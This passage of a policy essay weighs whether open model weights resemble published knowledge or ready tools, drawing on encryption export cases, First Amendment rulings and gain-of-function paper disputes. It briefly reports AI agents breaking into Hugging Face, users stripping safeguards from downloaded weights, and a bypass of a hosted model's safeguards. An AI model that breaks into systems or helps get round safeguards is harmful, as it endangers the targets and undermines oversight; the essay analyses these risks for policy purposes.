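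The limits of testing matter more when nobody can reverse the decision to release a model's weights. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

Bengio and colleagues warn that when assessors judge each release by its marginal risk, small increases that each look acceptable can add up to a large one. Nobody can withdraw the earlier models, so they raise the level of what people can already do, and assessors measure the next release against that higher level. If ten releases in a row each raised the risk by 5 percent, they would together raise it by about 63 percent.

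### Three claims that need separate evidence

When critics call weights a working capability, they may be making any of three claims:

- A user need not understand the model to run it.
- A user need not be skilled in the task to get a useful result.
- The model may carry out the task with no user directing each step.

People often run these together, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

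People routinely run models without understanding them. James Landay points out in Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough* that someone can download and run a model without being able to see how its developer built it or "why it behaves the way it does". Even developers don't fully understand their models, because models learn their structure from data instead of having it programmed in. This distinguishes a model from a paper, but it is just as true of harmless models, so it is little evidence of danger.

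A user who can run a model may still need skill in the task. Zhang's scheme for describing attackers rates their technical sophistication separately from their prior knowledge of the field. A good programmer may be able to install a model and remove its safeguards, yet not know whether its advice about growing a virus is sound.

Zhang reports that before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the company tested it on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge in biology, the practical know-how that written instructions do not fully convey. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the best models in the test came within five points of the estimate for human experts. These results show that models can answer the questions, but not that a novice could make an experiment work by following the answers. Researchers test that with uplift trials,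 which compare people who have the model with people who don't.

Whether model weights are a working capability probably depends on the task. If someone asks for help with laboratory work, the model produces advice that the user still has to understand and carry out. The user is then in much the same position as the reader of a paper, except that they can ask the model questions. If someone asks for a computer program, the model may produce a finished program.

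A model that needs no direction would differ most from a paper, because a paper never carries out its own method. Developers get this behaviour by building an agent, which is a model connected to tools and run in a loop so it can complete tasks with many steps. Toh and Jain propose a scale of autonomy from 0 to 4. At level 0, a system only responds to direct prompts. At level 2, it carries out multi-step plans while people check its progress. At level 4, it can acquire resources, start more agents or change its own deployment.

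A model's place on this scale depends on the software around it as well as its weights. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or, with different software, work for hours with access to someone's email and bank account. Bengio and colleagues describe limiting an agent by making it wait for human approval or by running it in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what it can affect. A company that hosts an agent can impose these limits on its users, but someone who runs downloaded weights can leave them out.

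To show that a released model can work without direction, researchers must give it tools and a task and record how often it finishes without help. Results from closed models aren't direct evidence. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents could break into a real company, but the agents were OpenAI's, so it doesn't show that a model anyone can download could have done the same.

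## Cryptographic source code, and the line between a text and a tool

If readiness is a matter of degree, applying different rules to texts and tools means drawing a line somewhere on the scale. US officials tried to do this in the 1990s with encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government put strong encryption on its list of munitions, largely because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. People needed a licence to send encryption software abroad, but not scientific publications. Cryptographers publish working programs as well as equations, so officials had to decide how to treat a published program.

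### The same code in a book and on a disk

Programmers write source code, the form of a program that people can read. Another program, called a compiler, translates it into object code, which a processor can run.

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an American engineer, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with a long section of source code at the back. The department answered that the book was in the public domain and outside its authority. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the book's source code. In May the department told him the disk was a munition. It said the disk didn't match the book exactly, because each program was in its own file and someone could easily compile it.

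Karn sued, and a federal judge in Washington ruled against him in March 1996. The judge held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the government put on the munitions list. He assumed for the sake of argument that source code was speech, but found that the government was restricting the disk because of what a computer could do with it, not because of the ideas in it. An appeals court sent the case back the following year, after the Commerce Department had taken over regulation of most encryption exports. No higher court decided whether the law could treat the disk differently from the book.

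The State Department's distinction recognized that the disk saved its user some work. Anyone abroad could buy the book and type in the programs, but typing in a long program takes days, and one wrong character can stop it from working, whereas copying a disk takes a minute. Critics of open-weight release now say that weights save their users work in the same way.

Under its rules of December 1996, the Commerce Department continued to let printed books of encryption source code leave the country freely while restricting the export of the same code in electronic form. It also reserved the right to control printed code that a machine could scan.

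Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a program for encrypting email, in 1991. Copies soon spread abroad, and federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in January 1996. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the source code of version 5.0, which ran to about 6,000 pages, and the books left the country legally. The company designed the pages for scanning, with a checksum on each line so that software could detect misread characters. Volunteers in Europe, coordinated from Norway, scanned the pages, corrected the errors and compiled a working program. By their own count, more than 70 people spent over 1,000 hours on the work.

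These volunteers didn't need to understand cryptography. They used the books as a slow way of moving a file, so the printed pages were much closer to a tool than the export rules allowed for. Once they had put the finished program online, nobody else needed to scan anything. A government that relies on a text being hard to turn into a tool is therefore relying on everyone who could do it either not to do it or to keep the result private.

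### What the courts made of source code

The idea that code can be speech goes back to a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) describes the case in detail. Bernstein wanted to publish a paper about Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised, along with its source code. The State Department refused to let him publish either. He sued under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, and won in a federal district court. The judge compared source code to mathematical and musical notation and wrote that object code was a language too.

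Chilson and Whitehair relied on the district judge's view of object code when they compared object code with model weights in the Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024). That view is the weakest part of the case to rely on. An appeals court agreed with Bernstein in May 1999, but it limited its ruling to source code and expressly declined to decide about object code. Rozenshtein notes that later courts have avoided repeating the district judge's view.

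The appeals judges reasoned that cryptographers express scientific ideas in source code much as mathematicians express them in equations. The government replied that it wanted to control only what the code did once someone had compiled it. The judges answered that programmers write source code partly for other people to analyse, and that a text doesn't lose all protection because it also has a use. They also objected to the licensing system because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants could not count on a prompt decision or a review by a court. One of the three judges dissented because he thought the basic function of encryption source code was to control a computer.

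The ruling has no legal force. The appeals court withdrew it so that a larger group of its judges could hear the case, and the government let Bernstein publish before they decided. Other courts still followed its reasoning. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department had told him that he could export a printed chapter containing the code but needed a licence for the electronic version, just as the State Department had told Karn. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because code is an "expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas" about programming. The court did not decide whether the export rules were lawful, because the department had relaxed them that January. People could post encryption source code publicly as long as they notified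 the government.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned DeCSS, a program that removes the copy protection from DVDs. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted it. US copyright law bans the distribution of such programs, and the film studios won an injunction against him. A third appeals court agreed that the First Amendment covers computer code but upheld the injunction. It wrote that a blueprint or a recipe has no functional result without "human comprehension of its content, human decision-making, and human action". Code, it said, can make a computer carry out a task at once and send the results around the world, sometimes after only "a single click of a mouse".

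This is nearly the same as the distinction between published knowledge and ready-to-run capability. That distinction fits weights less well when the model only gives advice, because advice is a kind of recipe that someone still has to follow. The program in *Corley* finished its whole task inside the computer.

The injunction did not remove DeCSS from circulation, because other people had already copied it. Opponents of the ruling set out to show that no clear line separates a program from a description of one. They printed the code on T-shirts, and one programmer wrote out the method as a series of haiku. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, collected these versions in an online gallery. Copies of the program survived, and so did several texts from which a competent programmer could rebuild it, including the haiku, which a judge would find hard to ban.

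The judges treated DeCSS as speech and still let the studios suppress it, because the First Amendment allows some restrictions on speech when the government has good enough reasons. So a ruling that weights are speech would make them harder to restrict, but the government could still regulate them, and the ruling would not establish how dangerous they are.

### Whether weights are speech

In March 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a comment to NTIA that cited the encryption cases. The signatories warned that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights violate the First Amendment and "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote his article in reply. He supports open models in general, but he thinks weights differ from source code in the way that mattered to the judges in Bernstein's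 case.

He argues that people use source code to explain ideas to one another, but use weights almost entirely to make a machine do something. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code for a toy model, but even an expert can't tell what its weights do by reading them, and has to run the model or analyse it with other software.

Defenders can answer that researchers learn a great deal from weights by doing exactly that. Rozenshtein responds with an argument from Orin Kerr, a law professor who criticised the Junger decision soon after it appeared. Kerr argued that the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand one over and let the other person take it apart, but that this doesn't turn the padlock into speech. Everything is informative about itself in this sense, and robbing a bank is the most instructive way to teach bank robbery. On this argument, scientists may need the weights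 themselves in order to study them, but that doesn't make the weights a text.

Rozenshtein also considers the objection that scientific data can be as unreadable as model weights. Nobody learns much from reading the raw output of a DNA sequencer, but a government that banned its publication would face a serious free-speech challenge. He replies that scientists publish data mainly to describe the world, while developers publish weights mainly so that people can run them. This reply is about typical use, so it would be weaker for a model that researchers released with all its training records so that others could study how it learned.

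He allows two exceptions. Someone might distribute weights as a protest, which would express a message. And a restriction on weights might stop people from using models at all, which could violate the users' rights, just as a ban on selling a video game would. He thinks the second exception rarely matters because most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. In June 2026, however, a single government letter led Anthropic to shut off two hosted models for everyone, which gave users who had relied on hosted access good reason to want a copy of some model's weights.

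Paradis's *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024) makes the fullest case on the other side. Strict scrutiny, the most demanding test US courts apply, requires the government to show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more than it has to. Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, distinguishes the algorithm that runs a language model from the weights it runs on. The algorithm is a set of instructions, which courts give governments a fair amount of room to regulate. The weights are data that encode a vast collection of human writing, and a developer has chosen what to put in the collection and how heavily to count each part. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that compiling other people's speech is itself expressive, even when an algorithm does much of the sorting.

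On readability, Paradis points out that nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either. People store nearly all electronic speech in a form that only a machine can decode, and music gets full protection even though it has no literal meaning. He adds that a model carries a point of view, since one trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts.

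The comparison with a disc counts against the claim that weights can't be speech *because* nobody can read them, but it supports little else. A player recovers one recording from a disc, whereas a model produces new text in response to what the user asks, including text that nobody in the training data wrote. Paradis concedes that models abstract their data far more than ordinary compression does, but says that existing law gives no reason to care. The difference does matter for permanence, because people download a recording to hear what is on it and a model to get work done.

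His argument also covers only language models. He assumes that a model trained on protein-folding data gets whatever protection scientific data gets. Some of the models that worry biologists most are this kind, so even a court that agreed with him might allow restrictions on them.

Mark and Scher (2025) take almost the opposite view to Paradis. In *Governing AI R&D*, they conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even so, they class a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint, meaning that officials decide in advance what people may publish, which US courts dislike more than punishment afterwards. Scher works at MIRI, which wants strict limits on advanced AI, so he and Mark are conceding a legal obstacle to limits it favours. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, however, Rozenshtein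 and two co-authors call the free-speech objection to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the most expensive models, "quite weak".

*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, defends the text that models produce by appealing to the public's right to receive information. Its examples include a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans ask the Post Office for permission to receive a Chinese magazine. An American might claim a similar right to download a Chinese model, but the analogy depends on treating the model as something to read. The paper's main argument is about answers, which a user can also get from a hosted model. It responds to *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal judge declined to dismiss a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide and doubted that a chatbot's words were speech. The case later settled. If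 courts are unsure whether a chatbot's words are speech, even though anyone can read them, they have even less settled law to apply to the weights.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that the answer is unclear but proposes that any licensing system for weights include First Amendment protections. The judges in Bernstein's case had a similar concern about officials who could refuse a licence with no deadline for deciding and no review by a court. Such protections would be useful even if weights are purely tools, because officials could still arbitrarily refuse a licence to a developer who wants to release a harmless model.

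### How far apart the text and the tool are

The blogger Alec Muffett answered Rozenshtein's article with "Poppycock" and jokingly predicted that people would print model weights on T-shirts by 2026. In the 1990s, activists had worn T-shirts printed with a few lines of code that performed strong encryption. Any useful language model is too large to fit on a T-shirt. The table shows how many pages it would take to print a model's weights, assuming 5,000 weights per page, compared with 6,000 pages for PGP.

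| Model | Number of weights | Pages | Multiple of PGP's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version (2019) | 124 million | 24,800 | 4 |
| GPT-2, largest version (2019) | 1.5 billion | 300,000 | 50 |
| LLaMA, largest version (2023) | 65 billion | 13 million | 2,200 |
| A model with 744 billion weights | 744 billion | 149 million | 25,000 |

These figures understate the number of pages needed, because at four characters per weight they assume 20,000 characters per page, several times as many as an ordinary printed page holds. Even at that density, a scanner reading 100 pages a minute, day and night, would need nearly three years to scan the largest model. The same weights stored at two bytes each take up about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on one portable drive.

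A determined group could have printed and scanned the smallest GPT-2, so the same route is possible in principle for weights. But the people who printed PGP used an exemption that officials had made for things people read. Nobody would print a model except to turn it back into a file, and a judge who saw 149 million pages of numbers would probably not consider them a scientific publication.

The distance between a paper about a model and the model itself matters more. The volunteers in Europe turned the text of PGP into a working program with 1,000 hours of dull labour, so officials could not keep the two apart for long. Someone who has the papers behind a leading language model, and even the training code, still has to pay to train it. Defenders who cite the encryption dispute are right that a government can't separate knowledge from tools in encryption, but in AI the cost of training separates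 them until a developer publishes the weights.

The dispute is also a poor guide to how much harm to expect from released weights. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, such as shoppers, banks and dissidents. Criminals use it to hide, and intelligence agencies lost some of their ability to listen, but encrypting an email doesn't give anyone access to another person's computer. The world got on well after PGP, a defensive tool, spread, but that is weak evidence about a model that might help someone attack. DeCSS is the closer precedent, because its users defeated a protection that somebody else had put in place, though the studios stood to lose only money.

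### How export officials treated published weights

US export rules generally don't cover published information and software. Encryption software was an exception for much of the 1990s. When officials considered AI models, they returned to the general principle.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created the first control on model weights. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reports that the rule took effect on January 13 and gave exporters until May 15 to comply with most of it. The law firm King & Spalding says BIS excluded all open-weight models, as well as closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ computational operations. The control on closed weights made abroad still applied if an exporter fine-tuned or quantized the model first, according to the text in AGORA's *AI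 Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that BIS exempted published weights because it judged that their benefits currently outweighed their risks. BIS had not concluded that weights were speech, and it could judge the next model differently. The exemption meant that a US company could have published a very powerful model's weights to everyone without a licence, but would have needed one to send them privately to a single customer in an unfriendly country. This makes little sense as a way of limiting who gets the weights, but more sense as an admission that a licence is useless for files that anyone can already download.

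The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Its use of export law a year later showed how much easier it is to control a hosted model than released weights. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government acted after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Gold (2026) in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the department's claim that access to a model counts as an export as novel. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The government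 lifted the controls on June 30.

That same month the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used in July to contain the break-in. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that such models have no American off switch. If someone had found a dangerous use for GLM 5.2, the Commerce Department could have written to Z.ai or to US companies hosting it, but none of them could have disabled the copies on other people's machines. The episode with Anthropic also gave foreign businesses a reason to prefer models that nobody could take away from them.

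In late July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on a trade blacklist and that China was weighing export restrictions that might cover open-weight models. In August, the White House told AI companies that it would not test Chinese open-weight models under its new voluntary safety framework, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

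BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the export category for model weights among the parts BIS removed. Published weights had never been in that category, so the change directly affects only closed weights. The department's June letter suggests that it thinks it can control a closed model without the category.

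In the same rule, BIS tightened its controls on hardware. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of this, because it previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. Khawam had argued in September that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate because a company needs many of them to train a leading model. The new licences could therefore delay the next Chinese open-weight release, but they don't affect anyone who already has an earlier model's weights and a computer that can run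 them.

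## Gain-of-function papers, and the skill that print does not carry

Volunteers scanned PGP's printed source code and turned it back into a working program. But a reader who wants to make a virus from a biology paper needs a laboratory, materials and people who can make the experiment work, so papers about dangerous pathogens are a good test of how long a publication stays usable. Several of the best-known disputes over such papers concern gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. The controversial experiments make a pathogen more transmissible or more dangerous.

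### The 1918 influenza genome

Resnik (2024), in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, puts the death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic at about 50 million. The virus killed many healthy young adults, whom flu usually spares. *Integrating evolutionary aspects into dual-use discussion* says researchers puzzled for decades over why it was so deadly and what health officials could learn from it. In October 2005, US government scientists reported in *Science* that they had reconstructed the virus, and its full genome went into GenBank, a public database. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which the government had set up in 2004 to advise on research that people could misuse, had quickly supported publication.

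Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, objected in the *New York Times* on October 17. They called publication "extremely foolish" and the genome "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction", in a passage reproduced that day by Boing Boing (2005). They argued that no responsible scientist would publish precise designs for an atomic bomb, and that publishing the genome was worse because making a virus requires nothing as rare as plutonium or enriched uranium. In an extract on the mailing list Politech, they suggested that scientists publish particular insights, such as which mutation might explain the virus's virulence, without the whole sequence. According to the Foresight Institute, they also wanted international agreements to limit such publications and a new "Manhattan Project" for defences against viruses.

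In The Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’*, Kurzweil asked for the sequence to be removed from the web. Nobody took it down, and by then anyone who wanted a copy could have made one, as people later did with LLaMA's weights.

Phillip Sharp, a biologist at MIT, defended publication in an editorial in *Science*, arguing that researchers needed the information to prepare for the next pandemic. Others pointed out that many people had some immunity from later strains descended from the 1918 virus, and that existing flu drugs had worked in animals against viruses carrying some of its genes. Both points are about whether a virus made from the genome would still have the effect it had in 1918. Kurzweil and Joy were mostly worried about whether people could use the genome at all. They admitted that making the virus from scratch would be difficult, but when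 they compared it with making a bomb, they wrote mainly about the materials each requires and much less about skill.

No one is known to have used the 1918 virus in an attack in the two decades since publication. That gives defenders of publication some support, but very few people try to start a pandemic, so the absence of an attack is weak evidence of how hard one would be.

### The H5N1 papers

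The board was much less relaxed six years later. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had made a version of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use in place of people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", as quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, had reached similar results. Fouchier had sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

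In December 2011 the NSABB asked both journals to publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Approved researchers would get the full versions, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the request unprecedented, and *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* finds no earlier case of anyone withholding publicly funded results after scientists had submitted them.

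The board feared that someone could use the papers to cause a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918, and its chair said it thought the possible harm outweighed the benefit. Opponents replied that health agencies needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds, and that the same virus might arise naturally. They also doubted that details sent to hundreds of laboratories would stay secret. The ordinary rules of science supported both sides. *Dual dual-use research of concern* says that a paper must contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work, but that editors should consider changing or refusing a paper whose potential harm outweighs its benefit to society.

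In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers agreed to suspend this kind of work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* Meanwhile the Dutch government told Fouchier he needed an export licence to publish, under a European regulation against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He applied under protest and got one.

The NSABB reversed itself in March 2012, voting unanimously to let Kawaoka publish his revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to let Fouchier do so. The revisions made clear that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, and the board had heard more about how the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains. Officials had also failed to find a workable way to give the details to only some scientists. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published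 Fouchier's in June.

The failed plan resembles Meta's attempt to share LLaMA's weights only with approved researchers. In both cases the owners wanted to include enough outsiders to be useful to science, but few enough to keep the material secret. Fouchier had announced his main result in Malta before the board saw his paper, so redaction could have withheld the method but not the fact that it worked.

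### Horsepox, and an older publication that became easier to use

In January 2018, David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta reported in *PLOS ONE* that they had made live horsepox virus from DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. Horsepox isn't known to be dangerous to people and may be extinct in nature, but it is related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it.

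Evans argued that scientists had long known such a synthesis was possible, and that showing it would end a fruitless debate and might lead to a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics, including the biosecurity scholars Gregory Koblentz and Tom Inglesby, replied that good smallpox vaccines already existed and that the work made it easier to bring back smallpox at a time when most people had no immunity. Two other journals had turned the paper down. *PLOS ONE* consulted its committee on research that could be misused, which judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

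The smallpox genome had been public since the 1990s, when nobody could have built a virus of that size from its sequence. If the critics were right about the horsepox work, it made a 25-year-old publication more usable than when it first appeared. So published knowledge can become more or less usable over time, and the people who decide to publish can't know in advance which will happen.

### US policy after the disputes

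US officials gradually shifted their attention from papers to experiments. The government stopped funding some gain-of-function work in 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, and resumed in 2017 under a new review procedure. A broader policy written in 2024 was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed with no new policy.

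The replacement came more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, bans federal funding for research that could have "significant negative societal consequences" and that aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it evade vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. An independent body reviews proposals that might meet the definition. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

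By contrast, the policy does little about publication. Under it, researchers should explain their precautions if a journal asks, and editors "could consider" stricter review than usual for such manuscripts. If nobody does an experiment, there is no paper to redact, so officials avoid the problem the NSABB could not solve in 2012.

The seven outcomes would seem to cover the 1918 reconstruction and the H5N1 experiments, if reviewers thought the consequences could be serious enough. The policy would not have stopped the horsepox work, which Evans did in Canada with company funding. A working group is considering what to do about privately funded research.

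Scientists disagree about the policy. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which warns that broad categories will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Even some supporters of tighter rules fear that the vague wording will confuse researchers, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). In *Headwinds and harm*, the virologist Wain-Hobson calls the policy excellent and challenges its opponents to name one case in which making a pathogen more dangerous helped develop a test, drug or vaccine.

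In late 2026 the policy was only partly in operation. Agencies had until mid-October to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to create their own review panels. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies finish.

### What laboratories can't learn from papers

The board that tried to redact the H5N1 papers assumed that a malicious reader could follow them. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) criticises the board for hardly testing that assumption. The board spoke to the lead scientists but not to the people who had done the laboratory work, and it learned how difficult the experiment had been only after making its recommendation.

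Such a reader may lack tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for skill that people can't fully put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins looked for its effects in *The TEA Set* (1974), a study of British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. He found none that had succeeded using written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff, though some laboratories with this contact still failed. Some of the missing knowledge was as simple as the length of a wire in the circuit, which the people with working lasers hadn't always realised was important.

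Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye found the same thing in biology. Scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute, a US research centre, published a paper in 2010 about a harmless bacterium with a manufactured genome. The paper has only two sentences about the trouble they had with one crucial step. In interviews, they said that the step had failed for two years and that the scientist responsible had wanted to give up. A colleague later worked beside her with the same materials and copied her as closely as he could, but he got 20 successful colonies while she got 2,000.

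They also cite the drug company Amgen, which could not reproduce 89 percent of the findings in 53 major cancer papers. This is weaker evidence for tacit knowledge, because some of the original findings may have been wrong. In the side-by-side comparison at the Venter Institute, we know the method worked because one of the two people succeeded with it.

If part of the knowledge exists only in people, it can be lost when they are gone. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this to the atomic bomb in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), for which they interviewed American weapon designers. The designers relied heavily on judgement they had acquired by designing and testing weapons. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from its spies, and several British scientists had helped to build it, yet both countries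 took longer than the Manhattan Project to build their own. They also had to produce the plutonium, so missing skill explains only part of the delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a generation of designers retired without training successors, people who later wanted nuclear weapons would have to partly reinvent them. They did not think this would be impossible, and later inventors would have better computers and would know that such weapons could be built.

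Something like this has since happened on a small scale. In the 2000s, American engineers refurbishing old warheads found that nobody could make a classified material called Fogbank. Auditors reported in 2009 that the government had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who had worked on it had retired or left. Recovering the process took years. Poor record-keeping was as much to blame as the loss of tacit knowledge, but the engineers could not work out how to make more Fogbank from the complete warheads in storage.

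Biological weapons programmes have had similar difficulties. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye report that Soviet scientists at three institutes took 20 years to develop an antibiotic-resistant plague strain. Large teams, including the scientists who had created the original strains, spent about five years scaling up anthrax and smallpox for production. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists, including a virologist, but still failed with biological weapons. When members sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, they used an animal vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have developed the disease. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also blames secrecy within such groups, which keeps members from sharing what they have learned, and leaders who may value loyalty above competence.

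The ability to use a published method can therefore be lost when the last people who could make it work retire, even if the paper remains permanently in every library and anyone can get it.

### Kits, mail-order DNA and hired laboratories

Critics of this reassuring view think the skill barrier is falling. Companies sell kits for procedures that graduate students once spent months learning. Scientists can order DNA instead of making it and pay contract laboratories to do whole experiments. In 2002 researchers at Stony Brook, in New York, built poliovirus from published sequence data and mail-order supplies, and 16 years later the Alberta team made horsepox, a far larger virus. According to a World Health Organization summary, the horsepox work did not require exceptional skill, money or time.

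The usual reply is that these judgments come from experts. Evans had worked on poxviruses for decades, and a task that seems unexceptional in his laboratory may be hopeless elsewhere. The poliovirus synthesis, which critics often cite, can support either side. Kathleen Vogel interviewed the Stony Brook team for *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye recount her findings. The virologists stressed how carefully they kept their routines, materials and technicians the same. A researcher who had spent six years there could not repeat his own work when he went home to Belgium.

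A kit also helps only with the step its maker designed it for. When a multi-step experiment fails, the user still has to work out which step went wrong. Even so, companies have permanently removed the need for some of the skill, and the examples of failure from Aum and the Soviet Union are more than 30 years old. It seems likely that the routine steps now stop fewer people, and that finding the fault in a failed experiment remains the harder part.

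Buying DNA also creates a record and gives the seller a chance to refuse. In June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other executives and scientists asked US lawmakers to make sellers screen orders for synthetic DNA. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), they saw "a real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that had kept bad actors from biological weapons. Screening has moved slowly. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, described a federal standard due on October 13 that calls for companies to catch sequences by what they do as well as by their resemblance to known dangerous ones. The promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared 11 days before the deadline.

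### When a model reads the old papers

AI could make old papers easier to use, which neither their authors nor the NSABB could have planned for. Dangerous knowledge is often spread over many publications, each fairly harmless by itself. Few people have the time to find all of them or the training to see how they fit together. A language model has been trained on a great deal of scientific writing and can explain it at whatever level the user asks for.

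Combining scattered papers can produce something new. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, used only published facts to propose fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. One group of papers described changes in the blood of people with the syndrome, and a separate group described fish oil as having the opposite effects. Hardly anyone had cited both. A small clinical trial later gave his proposal some support.

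How much a model could help someone at a laboratory bench depends on which kind of tacit knowledge they lack. Collins later separated it into three kinds, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). People could write some of it down but haven't, because they are secretive or don't realise that it matters. Some of it is in the body, like a steady hand. The rest comes from belonging to a community and absorbing its habits. The length of the laser's wire is an example of the first kind, and a model that had seen enough laboratory notes and troubleshooting advice might well supply it. A model could also describe the hand movements of the woman at the Venter Institute, but her colleague watched them and still got a hundredth of her result. Researchers have run a randomized trial to test whether a model's help gets novices through real laboratory work.

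A hosted model can explain old papers as well as a downloaded one, but its host can still intervene. A developer who plans to release weights and worries about biological misuse has to address it beforehand, for example by keeping the model from learning the material.

### Deep Ignorance

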